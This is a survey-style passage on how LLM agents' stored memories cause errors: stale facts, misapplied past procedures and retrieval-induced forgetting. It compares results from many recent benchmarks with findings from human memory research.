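
Wording the instruction more firmly helps little. Some reviewers of MemoryAgentBench found the task artificial, and one asked about the effect of stating the rule more strongly in the prompt. In their published replies, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) report that telling GPT-4.1 mini to always overwrite the earlier fact raised its single-hop score from 36% to 40%. Telling it to overwrite only when the later fact explicitly negated the earlier one lowered the score to 28%. Wang and Sun also found that an instruction to forget helped little.

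A stronger model helps much more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, answered 90% of the single-hop questions correctly across all four list lengths.

### Old records or old training

In FactConsolidation, the old value is usually true in the real world, and the new one is often absurd. For example, the lists say that the capital of France is now Harare, Steve Jobs is chief executive of Microsoft, and Christianity began in Taipei. A model's training therefore favours the old statement. When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B no list, it answered none of the 74 conflict questions correctly, but 19 of the other 26. The result of the swap experiment could therefore reflect interference from the old statement, a preference for facts learned in training, or both.

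Another of their experiments suggests that what the model learned in training has a large effect. An early version of the prompt encouraged the model to answer "unknown" when unsure. Given only the newest statement, the model answered 25 of the 26 ordinary questions correctly but only 28 of the 74 conflict questions. It answered "unknown" to the other 46. The context window contained no old record that could have interfered, so the new facts most likely clashed with what the model had learned in training.

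But the model never gave the old value in those 46 cases. When the researchers added the old statement, it gave the old value 16 times. The clash with training was enough to make the model decline to answer, but it gave wrong answers only when the old statement was also present.

Poikarayil and colleagues point out that changing the order of the facts or using unfamiliar names would separate the two causes. A full experiment would compare three kinds of list with the same model:

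- a true fact followed by a false one, as in FactConsolidation
- a false fact followed by a true one
- two made-up facts about something with an invented name

If old statements alone cause the errors, the model should return the old value equally often in all three lists. If training alone causes them, they should almost disappear when the true fact comes last. If both contribute, errors should be most common in the first list, less common in the third, and least common in the second.

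Other researchers have run parts of this experiment. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, simulated a supply-chain assistant whose facts concern things with nonsense names. The assistant, running on GPT-5.6 Luna or a DeepSeek model, reads facts as they arrive, answers yes-or-no questions about them and stores its conclusions. A quarter of the facts are wrong at first, and corrections come 20 steps later. The researchers then asked 462 questions after corrections:

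| State of the memory store | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The outdated conclusion remains | 90.7% |
| An unrelated conclusion of the same length replaces it | 99.1% |
| Nothing replaces it | 99.6% |

This is nearly the same swap without help from training, and the outdated item still lowered the score by about eight points. Chae and colleagues also reversed the order in FactConsolidation so that the true fact arrived last. Conclusions the agent had stored earlier still lowered accuracy if the correction had made them wrong. Both tests concern conclusions drawn from an old fact rather than the fact itself, so they don't exactly match the missing parts of the experiment.

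*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested models on everyday choices, such as which meeting room to book, where training gives no reason to prefer one answer over another. When memory held both the old value and the correct one, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters chose the old value half the time, while those with 4 and 8 billion almost never did. However, the models picked from three options, and the earlier ICF-Bench results suggest that multiple choice hides errors of this kind.

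In CICM, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 91% of 20-line prompts with two old values of a variable, but the same model was right on only 44.6% of Poikarayil's four-line prompts with one old value. The comparison is rough because the formats differ, but training is the most obvious reason for so large a gap. On this evidence, old records interfere even when training is neutral, and training makes the interference much worse.

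This is fairly good news for the operations agent, since no training data will favour db-3 over db-5. The risk is greater when a command in a popular tool has changed since the agent was trained. An old note and many training examples then support the old form, while perhaps only one recent note supports the new one.

### Agents that have to act on the latest value

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures what agents do with simulated tools for customer support, IT operations and personal scheduling, whereas the tests above ask for an answer. In one session, a user gives the agent a fact, such as the amount of an agreed refund. The user revises the fact in a later session, and later still asks for something that depends on it. The agent can find the fact only in its memory, and it succeeds only if it makes the right change with its tools.

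In the pilot, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini looked up its memories by similarity. The search returned the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the share in which it did not, 0.45, the ignore rate. This is probably a slight overestimate, because a person who checked a sample of 100 episodes disagreed with the software's classification of seven, and in all seven the agent had used the latest value.

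The ignore rate also combines several behaviours, since the agent sometimes used the old value, sometimes averaged the two, and sometimes asked the user. In other tasks, agents with complete transcripts failed to use up to half of the facts they had. Proactive interference does not explain these failures, because none of those facts had changed. The tasks needed several facts at once, and the agents tended to use those worded most like the request.

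When facts had changed, agents with similarity search completed between 35% and 70% of the tasks, depending on the domain, with IT operations the worst. Agents with full transcripts completed 95% to 100%, even though the transcripts also contained the old values. The transcripts preserve the order of events, while the search returned old and new values together without dates. A careful person who found two undated notes, one for db-3 and one for db-5, would also have to guess. Many of the failures with similarity search are therefore probably due to missing information rather than interference.

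Each score in the pilot came from only about 20 memory-dependent tasks. When Mishra and Mishra repeated one combination of search and domain with three random seeds, the agent completed 45%, 90% and 75% of the tasks. The pattern still held in a larger experiment that added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On changed facts, models scored between 30% and 95% with similarity search, while every model scored 100% with full transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested only on customer support, scored 75% with search and 100% with transcripts.

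Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the customer-support memories. At the higher of two corruption rates, success fell by 25 points for a hybrid memory that combined a fact store with similarity search. This was the only statistically reliable harm. The fact store alone lost 20 points, but that drop wasn't statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

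Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. With full transcripts, it completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks that depended on changed facts. It quoted the right refund amounts but asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying them, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks scores this as a failure to use memory, though many companies would prefer this behavior.

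Adding dates to records should help, but only if the dates are right. Hu and Ramachandran gave their models a note with an old value, alongside a current entry from an authoritative source such as a calendar. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed the note when it was plainly old, but always followed it at the strongest setting, which made the note look newer than the entry. The smallest model, which made less use of dates, followed the note 63% of the time at that setting. A separate check showed that the larger models read the dates correctly.

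Trusting the later date is sensible, but an agent that does so can pick the wrong note when a date is misleading. Some software, such as Claude Code, dates notes by their last change. With such software, if the operations agent fixed a typo in its db-3 note yesterday, that note would now look newer than a db-5 note from last week.

### When nobody says that a fact has changed

People often don't say when an old fact has stopped being true. *STALE* tests two types of these cases, which it calls implicit conflicts. In the first, both messages concern the same thing. For example, a user based in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities at a flat they have just rented in Portland. In the second, a change in one thing affects another. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball.

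Language models wrote the scenarios and human experts reviewed them. Each pair of messages sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 152,000 tokens long, in which the other 48 conversations have no bearing on the answer. There are three kinds of question for each scenario:

- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day".
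- A practical request asks for a commuting plan for the week, with no mention of the bike or the leg.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of 55.2%. Qwen3.5-27B came second among the ordinary models with 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7%.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same thing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | Qwen3.5-27B, same thing | Qwen3.5-27B, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 76% | 42% |
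| False premise | 30% | 14% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Practical request | 71% | 55% | 39% | 23% |

These scores date from May 2026. Hu and Ramachandran still cited 55.2% as the best result in September, but models released since then may well do better.

Interference is unlikely to explain Gemini's fall from 92% to 30%, because both questions refer to the same scenarios and mention the old fact. When asked whether the fact still held, the model nearly always answered correctly that it didn't, but it usually answered as if the fact were still true when the question assumed so. The model could evidently find and interpret the new information, so the main problem seems to be that it doesn't check a user's assumptions before answering.

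The grading may exaggerate this. To pass, an answer has to question the premise or show awareness of the change. But someone with a broken leg might still want their bike maintained, and a person asked for a maintenance plan might simply write one. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample, but the human graders used the same rules. STALE has no scores for people answering the questions, so it is unclear how many would have noticed the change.

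### Old and new side by side in LightMem

STALE also tests five existing memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. Only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o mini alone, scoring 17.8% against 8.7%, so the researchers traced where it went wrong. LightMem extracts memories from each conversation, compares new ones with similar old ones to decide whether any need updating, and gives the model 20 memories for each question.

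| Question | New evidence retrieved | Old evidence ranked first | New evidence ranked first | Wrong despite new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 5.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 7.5% | 99.0% |
| Practical request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 78.6% |

The model usually received the new evidence, but LightMem had rarely marked the old memory as needing an update. When a new memory came in, the relevant old one was among the three most similar existing memories in 60.5% of cases. LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. If the 60.5% covers all 400 scenarios, that is about eight of 242.

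A similarity search is bound to favour the old memory when the question repeats its wording. But the old memory ranked first about equally often for direct questions and for questions with false premises, so ranking can't explain why the model did so much worse when the premise was false. Practical requests don't mention the old fact, and the old memory ranked first much less often for them, but the model still failed on 78.6% of those for which it had the new evidence. Better ranking alone would therefore not fix the problem.

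In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle for years mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. The model said the user had moved to Austin when asked directly, but it still gave Seattle resources when the user asked for neighbourhood resources there. For that question, the Seattle memory ranked first and the highest-ranked Austin memory was tenth.

In another case, a user who usually saw friends two nights a week started working night shifts, which left only one free evening. The user then asked about committing to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening. The old memory again ranked first and the new one fourth, but GPT-4o mini correctly advised against it. So the model can sometimes use a correction that ranks below the old memory. It did much better with CUPMEM, which scored 68.0%. CUPMEM is a prototype by the same researchers that decides which memories are out of date before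 any question arrives.

### Interference or a missed inference

Proactive interference requires two competing answers to the same cue, like "river" and "candle" for "table" in the AB–AC design. Poikarayil's swap fits this pattern because it gives two authors for one play. The move from Seattle to Portland nearly fits. Both messages suggest where the user lives, but the model has to infer that setting up utilities means moving in.

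The broken leg example is different because the user never says how they will now get to work, so there is no new answer to compete with the old one. The old memory isn't exactly false either, because the user did enjoy cycling. To give good advice, the model has to connect the injury to commuting and infer that the user can't cycle to work. A person who missed this would have failed to make an inference rather than forgotten something.

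Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on direct questions show roughly how much this extra step lowers accuracy. It scored 92% when both messages concerned the same thing and 69% when the effect was indirect. Some of the indirect scenarios require a difficult inference. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though a person might reasonably assume that the user was on holiday.

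To help separate the two causes, researchers could delete the conversation about cycling, keep the one about the leg, and ask for the commuting plan again. If the model still suggested cycling, the old memory couldn't be responsible, and the fault would lie in the model's inference. If it suggested a taxi only when the cycling conversation was missing, interference would be the better explanation. STALE always keeps both conversations, so its scores can't show how much each cause contributes.

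The researchers measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models, and the results somewhat support both explanations. On practical requests, correct answers were associated with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old one, as expected if the two compete. However, the researchers compared at most 20 examples in each group, and the pattern doesn't establish a cause. While reading the new conversation, the models also paid little more attention to the old one than to unrelated text nearby. This suggests that they don't revise an old belief when they read new information, and have to connect the two when asked a question.

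The operations agent could face the same problem if an engineer mentions that the company has closed one of its data centres. The message doesn't name db-3 or explicitly correct any note. The agent can work out that db-3 is gone only if it recorded where db-3 was.

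## When an old solution is carried into a new task

A long-running agent's notes also include procedures, lessons and beliefs about how a system behaves, and the agent may apply them to tasks they don't suit.

The closest finding in humans is mental set, the tendency to keep using a familiar method on a problem that calls for a different one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with 11 puzzles in which people had to measure out an amount of water using jars of different sizes. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes this experiment and later replications. In one puzzle, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour out enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method, B − A − 2C, solves several puzzles in a row.

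Luchins then gave people puzzles that had a simpler solution. In one, the jars held 15, 39 and 3 units and the target was 18. The recipe still works there, but A + C takes fewer steps. Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it, while nearly everyone without the practice used A + C. In another puzzle, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25. The recipe gives 42 there, and many of the people who had practised it never found the easy answer, A − C.

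Luchins's participants remembered the recipe and had all the numbers in front of them, but they used the recipe on the wrong problem. Their error was not a failure of recall, unlike errors in the AB–AC design, where people forget "candle" or say "river" instead. A change of category reduces proactive interference, but Luchins's puzzles all looked alike, which is probably why people kept using the recipe.

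If agents behave similarly, a stored procedure should make them fail some tasks they could solve without it and take longer than necessary on others. The failures would be examples of negative transfer, in which experience from one task lowers performance on another. A warning might help agents too, since more than half of the people Luchins told "Don't be blind" switched to the simple solutions.

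An early test on language models, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o worked examples before maths problems. The examples improved accuracy and didn't change the number of steps the models took. The paper treats the models' need for several steps as a sign of mental set, but it doesn't show Luchins's effect, because no example led a model to miss a better method. Agents with stored experience provide a better test of that effect.

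### How a resemblance becomes a wrong plan

The failure usually starts with retrieval. A procedure for melting tin shares most of its words with one for freezing tin, so a similarity search can easily return the wrong one. A solution's past success can also mislead the agent. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes cases in which a third factor explains both what is in memory and which action is correct. Suppose the operations agent's notes show that restarting the booking service always fixed slow pages. The restarts worked because the cause was always a memory leak. If the next slowdown comes from a full disk, the notes will still match the symptom, but a restart won't help.

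Memories that look relevant seem to be the main danger. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none, and collected 125 cases in which a run with one skill failed and a comparison run succeeded. Obviously irrelevant skills rarely caused these failures. In 86 cases, a skill on the right topic led the agent to omit something the task required or to get it wrong. However, the successful run used no skill in only 38 of the 125 cases. In the other 87, it used a different skill, which is weaker evidence that the first skill did harm.

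Once a memory is in the context window, the agent tends to adopt its plan immediately. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) wrote plausible but wrong advice for 77 tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out jobs such as editing a shop's listings. Five models followed the advice in their first action on 63–72% of tasks. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B did this, its success rate was 49.0% without the advice and 23.5% with it. The success rate of Gemma-4-E4B, a much weaker model, fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%.

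Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents lose more because they have more successes to lose. The size of Qwen's loss should be read with some caution, because the researchers chose tasks on which a memory had changed the outcome for one of two Qwen models. But they did not use Gemini 3 Flash to choose the tasks, and its success rate still fell from 46.3% to 27.8%. Advice shown at every step, as when an agent keeps its notes in the context window throughout a task, also hurt Qwen3.5-27B's performance more than advice shown only at the first step.

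Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't show that the agent uses the stored output, since similar tasks should often have similar answers. In a better test, a driving agent retrieved the same examples, but with its own stored outputs replaced by correct ones. Its performance changed at once, so the agent was using the contents of the examples.

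The main experiment compared four ways of filling the memory of agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and identified network attacks.

| What the memory keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
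| Attempts that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that saved nothing new, because they copied their own mistakes and then stored the copies. Most of those records were wrong from the start rather than stale. But Xiong and colleagues also found records that kept matching new tasks and rarely helped with them, a problem closer to mental set.

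The last step is a failure to check whether the plan fits. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work. They looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of negative transfer:

- Domain-mismatched anchoring: a memory resembles the task on the surface but comes from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
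- False validation confidence: the agent follows a remembered checking routine, passes its own superficial test and misses the formal requirements.
- Misapplied best practice: a pattern that worked elsewhere overrides what this task asks for, often with needless extra engineering.

In one case, an agent writing C++ followed a routine for writing files that came from work in R, a language for statistics.

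Agents sometimes skip checks, but they can also run too many. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the runs with and without the skill both succeeded, but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, at least one of which more than doubled. In 67 of these cases, the main cause was excessive checking. These agents resemble the people who kept pouring water from jar B when A + C would do. They may run every check in the old procedure without considering whether the procedure suits the task.

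### Commands and constants that no longer hold

A very small part of a stored procedure can spoil the whole procedure. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating food and putting it away. Before each of 134 tasks, the agent received ten records of similar tasks that an earlier agent had completed. The records used an older format for some commands.

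| Memory | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Original records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Original records, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records with commands updated | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but raised the smaller model's success rate from 20.1% to 82.1%. Shortening the records, which had been about 15,000 tokens long, barely helped that model, so length wasn't its main problem. The plans were still good, and the agent failed because it copied commands that no longer worked. Each invalid command probably also used up one of the 30 steps allowed for each task. The failure is more like an outdated fact in an otherwise sound procedure than like mental set.

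Li and colleagues built the correction into a program called MATE. It rewrites known old commands, removes obsolete instructions and then shortens the records, all without calling a language model. With about a tenth of the original text, the two models scored 81.3% and 93.3%. A bare list of corrected actions did nearly as well, at 79.1% and 91.8%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the corrected commands. Someone has to supply the list of old and new commands, and MATE leaves any command not on it unchanged.

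A hard-coded value can cause the same trouble in a much stronger agent. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed an agent through 25 games whose rules it had to work out by acting and watching how a grid of coloured cells changed. Each game has several levels, and a rule that holds on one can fail on the next. The agent keeps notes and small programs between turns and can search a log of every move and its result.

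In the game m0r0, one action brings two markers together on level 4. The same action moves them apart on level 5 and brings them together again on level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong. Two then rewrote their programs to take the direction as an input each time. At level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run only corrected the stored value, carried the correction into level 6 and was wrong again.

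Wu and colleagues describe this as the agent's most harmful kind of error, but it can't have hurt the third run much. That run cleared all 183 levels and scored 99.95% for efficiency, the highest of the seven runs in the study. A wrong move in these games usually wastes a few actions, whereas deploying to the wrong host can take a real service down. The same fix is easy to apply to deployment, since a script that requires the host name as an input can't silently reuse db-3.

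An agent running a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, undid this kind of repair in one game. It wrote a program that took the step size as an input, then replaced the program on the next level with a table of fixed values.

The agents' written notes were harder to keep consistent. In another game, an Opus 5 agent correctly recorded that the player occupied two cells, then added a mistaken "correction" that the player occupied one. Eighty actions later it restored the first claim, but it left both in the file without marking either as withdrawn. The agent coped because it could check the log, but after compaction, or with no such log, it would have only the two contradictory claims.

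The programs themselves rarely caused this problem, because the agents seldom reused them. Only 33 of the 630 calls between programs crossed from one level to the next. Agents abandoned 74% of the programs they had written before a level change. When they rewrote one, they usually kept the rules of the game and dropped the details of the level.

### Opposite goals

A retrieved procedure is especially dangerous when it was written for the opposite goal. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems, including their own, on four sets of tasks. One set was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments in which a serious mistake can make the score negative. On tasks that involved finding a living thing, an agent without memory succeeded, but Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory, scored −100 with one DeepSeek model and −80 with a stronger one.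 According to Zhu and colleagues, Hermes retrieved a concrete procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it word for word.

Some of the drop may come from parts of Hermes's design other than its memory. The agent that succeeded was a plain one, not Hermes with its memory turned off, and Hermes also did badly on most of the other tests.

STRATA's remedy is the contrast edge, a link between two stored procedures whose operations are opposites. When a search returns instructions for heating, the software also brings in the instructions for cooling, with a warning not to confuse them. The researchers turned this feature off and on within the same system, which is a fairer comparison than the one with Hermes:

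| Tasks | No contrast edges | Contrast edges |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| WebArena | 43.8 | 45.6 |

The gains are largest where opposite operations are common, as expected if the warning works as proposed. Without contrast edges, STRATA scored about the same on ScienceWorld as an agent with no memory, which scored 80.6. The ALFWorld result is more reliable because it comes from 134 tasks, while the ScienceWorld test had only 23.

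The rule that creates the links covers only two pairs of opposites: heat/cool and create/delete. Neither pair obviously applies to finding a living thing. The experiment is therefore good evidence about confusions between heating and cooling, but it doesn't show that contrast edges would have prevented the failure with Hermes. An operations agent would need its own list of opposites, such as "scale up" and "scale down".

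These results fit the finding that Luchins's warning helped people. A contrast edge identifies the two things the agent might confuse and supplies the right procedure alongside the wrong one. This may explain why contrast edges helped, while Wang and Sun found that an instruction to forget old values barely helped a model.

### A familiar route with a blocked aisle

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, tested what happens when part of a remembered plan stops working. A simulated robot had to find items in a warehouse in 100 cases. For each case, it received four expert demonstrations, in one of several forms, and started from a new position. The researchers then blocked a passage on the usual route but always left another way round.

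| What the robot remembers | Success, open route | Success, blocked route | Tried the blocked passage | Succeeded after trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its last six steps only | 22.3% | 10.0% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| Full demonstrations | 48.0% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| A written summary of items and routes | 44.0% | 17.3% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
| General navigation advice | 17.0% | 4.3% | 59.0% | 6.3% |
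| The part of a demonstration that matches the current view | 66.0% | 37.0% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Even a robot with no past experience tried the blocked passage 64.7% of the time, presumably because it lay on a natural path. The fourth column alone therefore doesn't show that robots were stubbornly following old routes. Only the written summary raised the rate of attempts by a wide margin. Robots with full or matching demonstrations recovered more often than robots without them, though they still failed about 70% of the time after meeting the obstacle. On balance, the partly outdated demonstrations were much better than nothing.

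With the summary, the robot's behavior comes closest to mental set, since it often tried the blocked passage and rarely recovered. Kim and colleagues found that general insights transfer better between coding tasks than detailed records, but the warehouse results complicate that conclusion. General advice was of little use there, and the robot coped worse with the obstacle when given a summary that named specific routes than when given detailed demonstrations. General lessons may be safer when the whole task changes, while details help when most of the old situation still holds. The robot's model ran with reasoning turned off, so a model that could reason about the obstacle might recover more often.

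With a single demonstration from the exact starting point, the robot that retrieved matching views succeeded every time, but from a new starting point it succeeded only 51.7% of the time. A perfect score on a repeated task is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do when the task changes slightly.

Tang and colleagues also replaced two of the four demonstrations with routes from other tasks. Success fell, but that could be because the robot had lost two relevant demonstrations. In one version, they chose replacements that overlapped with the correct route and might mislead the robot. The search retrieved these more often than unrelated routes, yet average success was no lower. A route recorded for another goal can still contain a useful section, so retrieving a memory from the wrong task isn't always a mistake.

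### Predictions from associative memory

*When Memories Collide*, the study of agents that change subject area, tests a more specific theory. In models of associative memory, a system stores memories as patterns that can overlap, so recalling one can bring in parts of another. The study takes three predictions from this theory: a minority of memories should cause most of the interference, memories from different subjects should compete when a search could return either, and giving memories more distinct codes, which neuroscientists call pattern separation, should reduce the problem.

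A system called AIM was built to test these predictions. It uses sparse encoding, which represents each memory with only a few active features so that memories overlap less. It also keeps an interference ledger, a running record of the interference linked to each memory, and has a gate that adjusts which memories get through. In the first experiments, interference was concentrated as predicted, and sparse encoding substantially reduced interference between subjects without lowering accuracy. AIM was also the most accurate system tested when the store was heavily loaded.

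Follow-up experiments with a different model changed the explanation, because the ledger mattered more than sparse encoding. Irrelevant text also affected the underlying model more in some subjects than in others.

This weakens the case for the theory, because sparse encoding is the part of AIM that follows most directly from ideas about overlapping memories. A ledger would be useful under almost any theory, since it identifies troublesome memories from experience without explaining the cause. The concentration of interference is also weak evidence for the theory, since a few badly worded or overly broad notes could produce it. The study supports tracking which memories do harm more than it supports the idea that agents' memories interfere in the way biological ones do.

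Xiong and colleagues got a similar practical result with a simpler record. Their software deleted a memory if the agent had retrieved it several times and the results had been poor on average. When the software judged results against the right answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The method depends on accurate judgements, and an agent at work rarely has the right answers to check against.

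### How often past experience helps

Many of these studies looked for failures, so their examples make memory seem more harmful than it usually is. Dong and colleagues picked their cases from a pool of up to 20,664 possible comparisons, and Chen and colleagues' main test gave agents deliberately wrong advice. Memories that agents had generated themselves had a small average effect across 684 WebArena tasks, with a gain of 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and a loss of 1.9 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Admitting only more relevant memories didn't help either model.

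In other tests, memory clearly improved average results. In the STRATA tests, six of the seven memory systems beat the agent without memory on all seven measures with both DeepSeek models. The seventh, Hermes, did worse in 11 of 14 comparisons. Li and colleagues also found a benefit when the records were fresh. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate rose from 72.4% to 79.9% on the household tasks and, with full records, from 25.5% to 38.3% on ScienceWorld.

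Kim and colleagues found a modest gain even when every memory came from a different coding benchmark. These are the scores for GPT-5 mini, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Benchmark | No memory | Detailed records | General insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Aider Polyglot | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
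| Terminal-Bench 2 | 31.5% | 27.0% | 36.0% |
| ReplicationBench | 11.1% | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MLGym-Bench | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |

The overall gain from insights is about 18 tasks out of 491. Insights didn't lower this model's score on any benchmark, while detailed records lowered it on two. The large swings on MLGym-Bench amount to a difference of one task out of about 12.

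Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing a change before submitting it. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gain. Likewise, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that 65.7% of the cases in its analysis involved a procedure that steadied the agent's actions, and only 4.5% involved supplying a missing fact. Such a procedure can also make an agent persist with a wrong approach, so the benefit and the harm may be hard to separate.

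An average can also hide many individual failures. With the outdated household records, GPT-5.4 mini failed 38 tasks that it could solve without them and solved 13 that it otherwise failed. Dong and colleagues report that even curated skills, which improve the average score on the SkillsBench benchmark, lowered success on 16 of its 84 tasks. An operations team deciding whether to let its agent reuse old procedures needs to know which tasks get worse, because saving a few minutes on every routine deployment may not make up for one failed database migration.

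## Retrieval-induced forgetting and whether agents show it

In the failures described so far, the agent retrieves old memories when it shouldn't. Retrieval-induced forgetting would cause the opposite problem, where the agent fails to retrieve a useful memory, such as the backup schedule for db-5, because it has been retrieving related ones.

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork introduced the standard experiment in 1994. In a typical version, people first study 48 pairs of a category and a word, such as FRUIT–orange, FRUIT–banana and WEATHER–storm, with six words in each of eight categories. They then practise recalling half the words from half the categories, using hints such as "FRUIT–or___". A few minutes later, they try to recall all 48. The practice phase creates three kinds of words:

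- practised words, such as orange
- related words that people didn't practise, such as banana
- unrelated words from categories that people didn't practise at all, such as storm

The unrelated words are the baseline because people practised neither them nor any other words in their categories. In a 2011 experiment by Goodmon and Anderson, people recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the unrelated words and 55% of the related ones, so practising some words lowered recall of related words by 13 percentage points. If people practise half of each chosen category, practice changes which words they recall without changing the total, since the average of 81% and 55% is 68%.

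### Why practice harms the neighbours

*Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) describes two main explanations. According to the inhibition account, banana comes to mind while people are trying to recall orange, and they suppress it, which weakens the memory of banana itself. According to the blocking account, practice strengthens the link between FRUIT and orange, so orange interferes with recalling banana at the final test, even though the memory of banana is unchanged.

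Jonker, Seli and MacLeod proposed a third explanation in 2013, based on context. They argued that at the final test, the cue FRUIT reminds people of the practice phase, where banana never appeared, while WEATHER reminds them of the original study phase, where they saw storm.

Several tests favour inhibition. People also have trouble recalling banana from a new cue such as YELLOW, and even recognising the word when they see it. If orange only blocked the link from FRUIT to banana, YELLOW should still work as a cue. Rereading "FRUIT–orange" makes orange easier to recall without requiring people to suppress banana, and it usually causes no forgetting.

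Other results are harder to explain this way. In some experiments, people saw a word and practised recalling its category, so they had no competing words to suppress. They later recalled the category's other words less well, though they could still recognise them. Bäuml and Kliegl therefore think that inhibition during practice and blocking during the test both contribute. Jonker and colleagues found effects that neither inhibition nor blocking predicts. They produced forgetting after rereading alone by changing people's mental context beforehand, and removed it by returning people to the context in which they had first studied the words.

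Many studies find that the forgetting is gone a day after practice. A delay before practice can also reverse the effect. In a 2023 experiment by Kriechbaum and Bäuml, practice two minutes after studying impaired recall of the other words, practice after 8 to 14 minutes made little difference, and practice after 20 minutes improved it. The usual explanation for the improvement is that recalling one item brings back the context in which people learned it, which then helps them recall the rest.

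An agent usually looks up a note days or weeks after writing it. After a delay that long, a person who looked up the host might well find the backup schedule easier to remember. But Wirth and Bäuml still found forgetting after a 15-minute delay when people studied words with their category labels and saw the labels again during practice. An agent's searches are closer to that case because they normally name the service every time. So even if agents' memories worked like people's, it would be unclear whether to expect harm.

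### What would have to change inside an agent

Reading a record doesn't change the results of an ordinary similarity search, so an agent that uses one should show no retrieval-induced forgetting, whichever explanation of the human effect is right. Reading a record is also more like rereading a word than recalling it, and rereading rarely causes this kind of forgetting in people.

Each explanation suggests a design feature that would produce the effect. Software could imitate inhibition by lowering a record's rank when a search returns it but the agent doesn't need it, and blocking by raising the rank of whatever the agent uses. The context account would apply to an agent that builds its search text from the recent conversation. If the agent had spent the morning on host names, its search text would match the backup schedule less well, though writing a fresh search for each question should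 fix that. A summary that keeps only what the agent has recently discussed would do more damage, because it hides the other records completely.

### Elaborating on one item among several

Forgetting could also occur inside the context window, without any change to a memory store. Li and Wang report an apparent case in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. After a model elaborated on one of several related items in its context window, recall of the others fell by 11.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 24.9 for Qwen2.5-72B.

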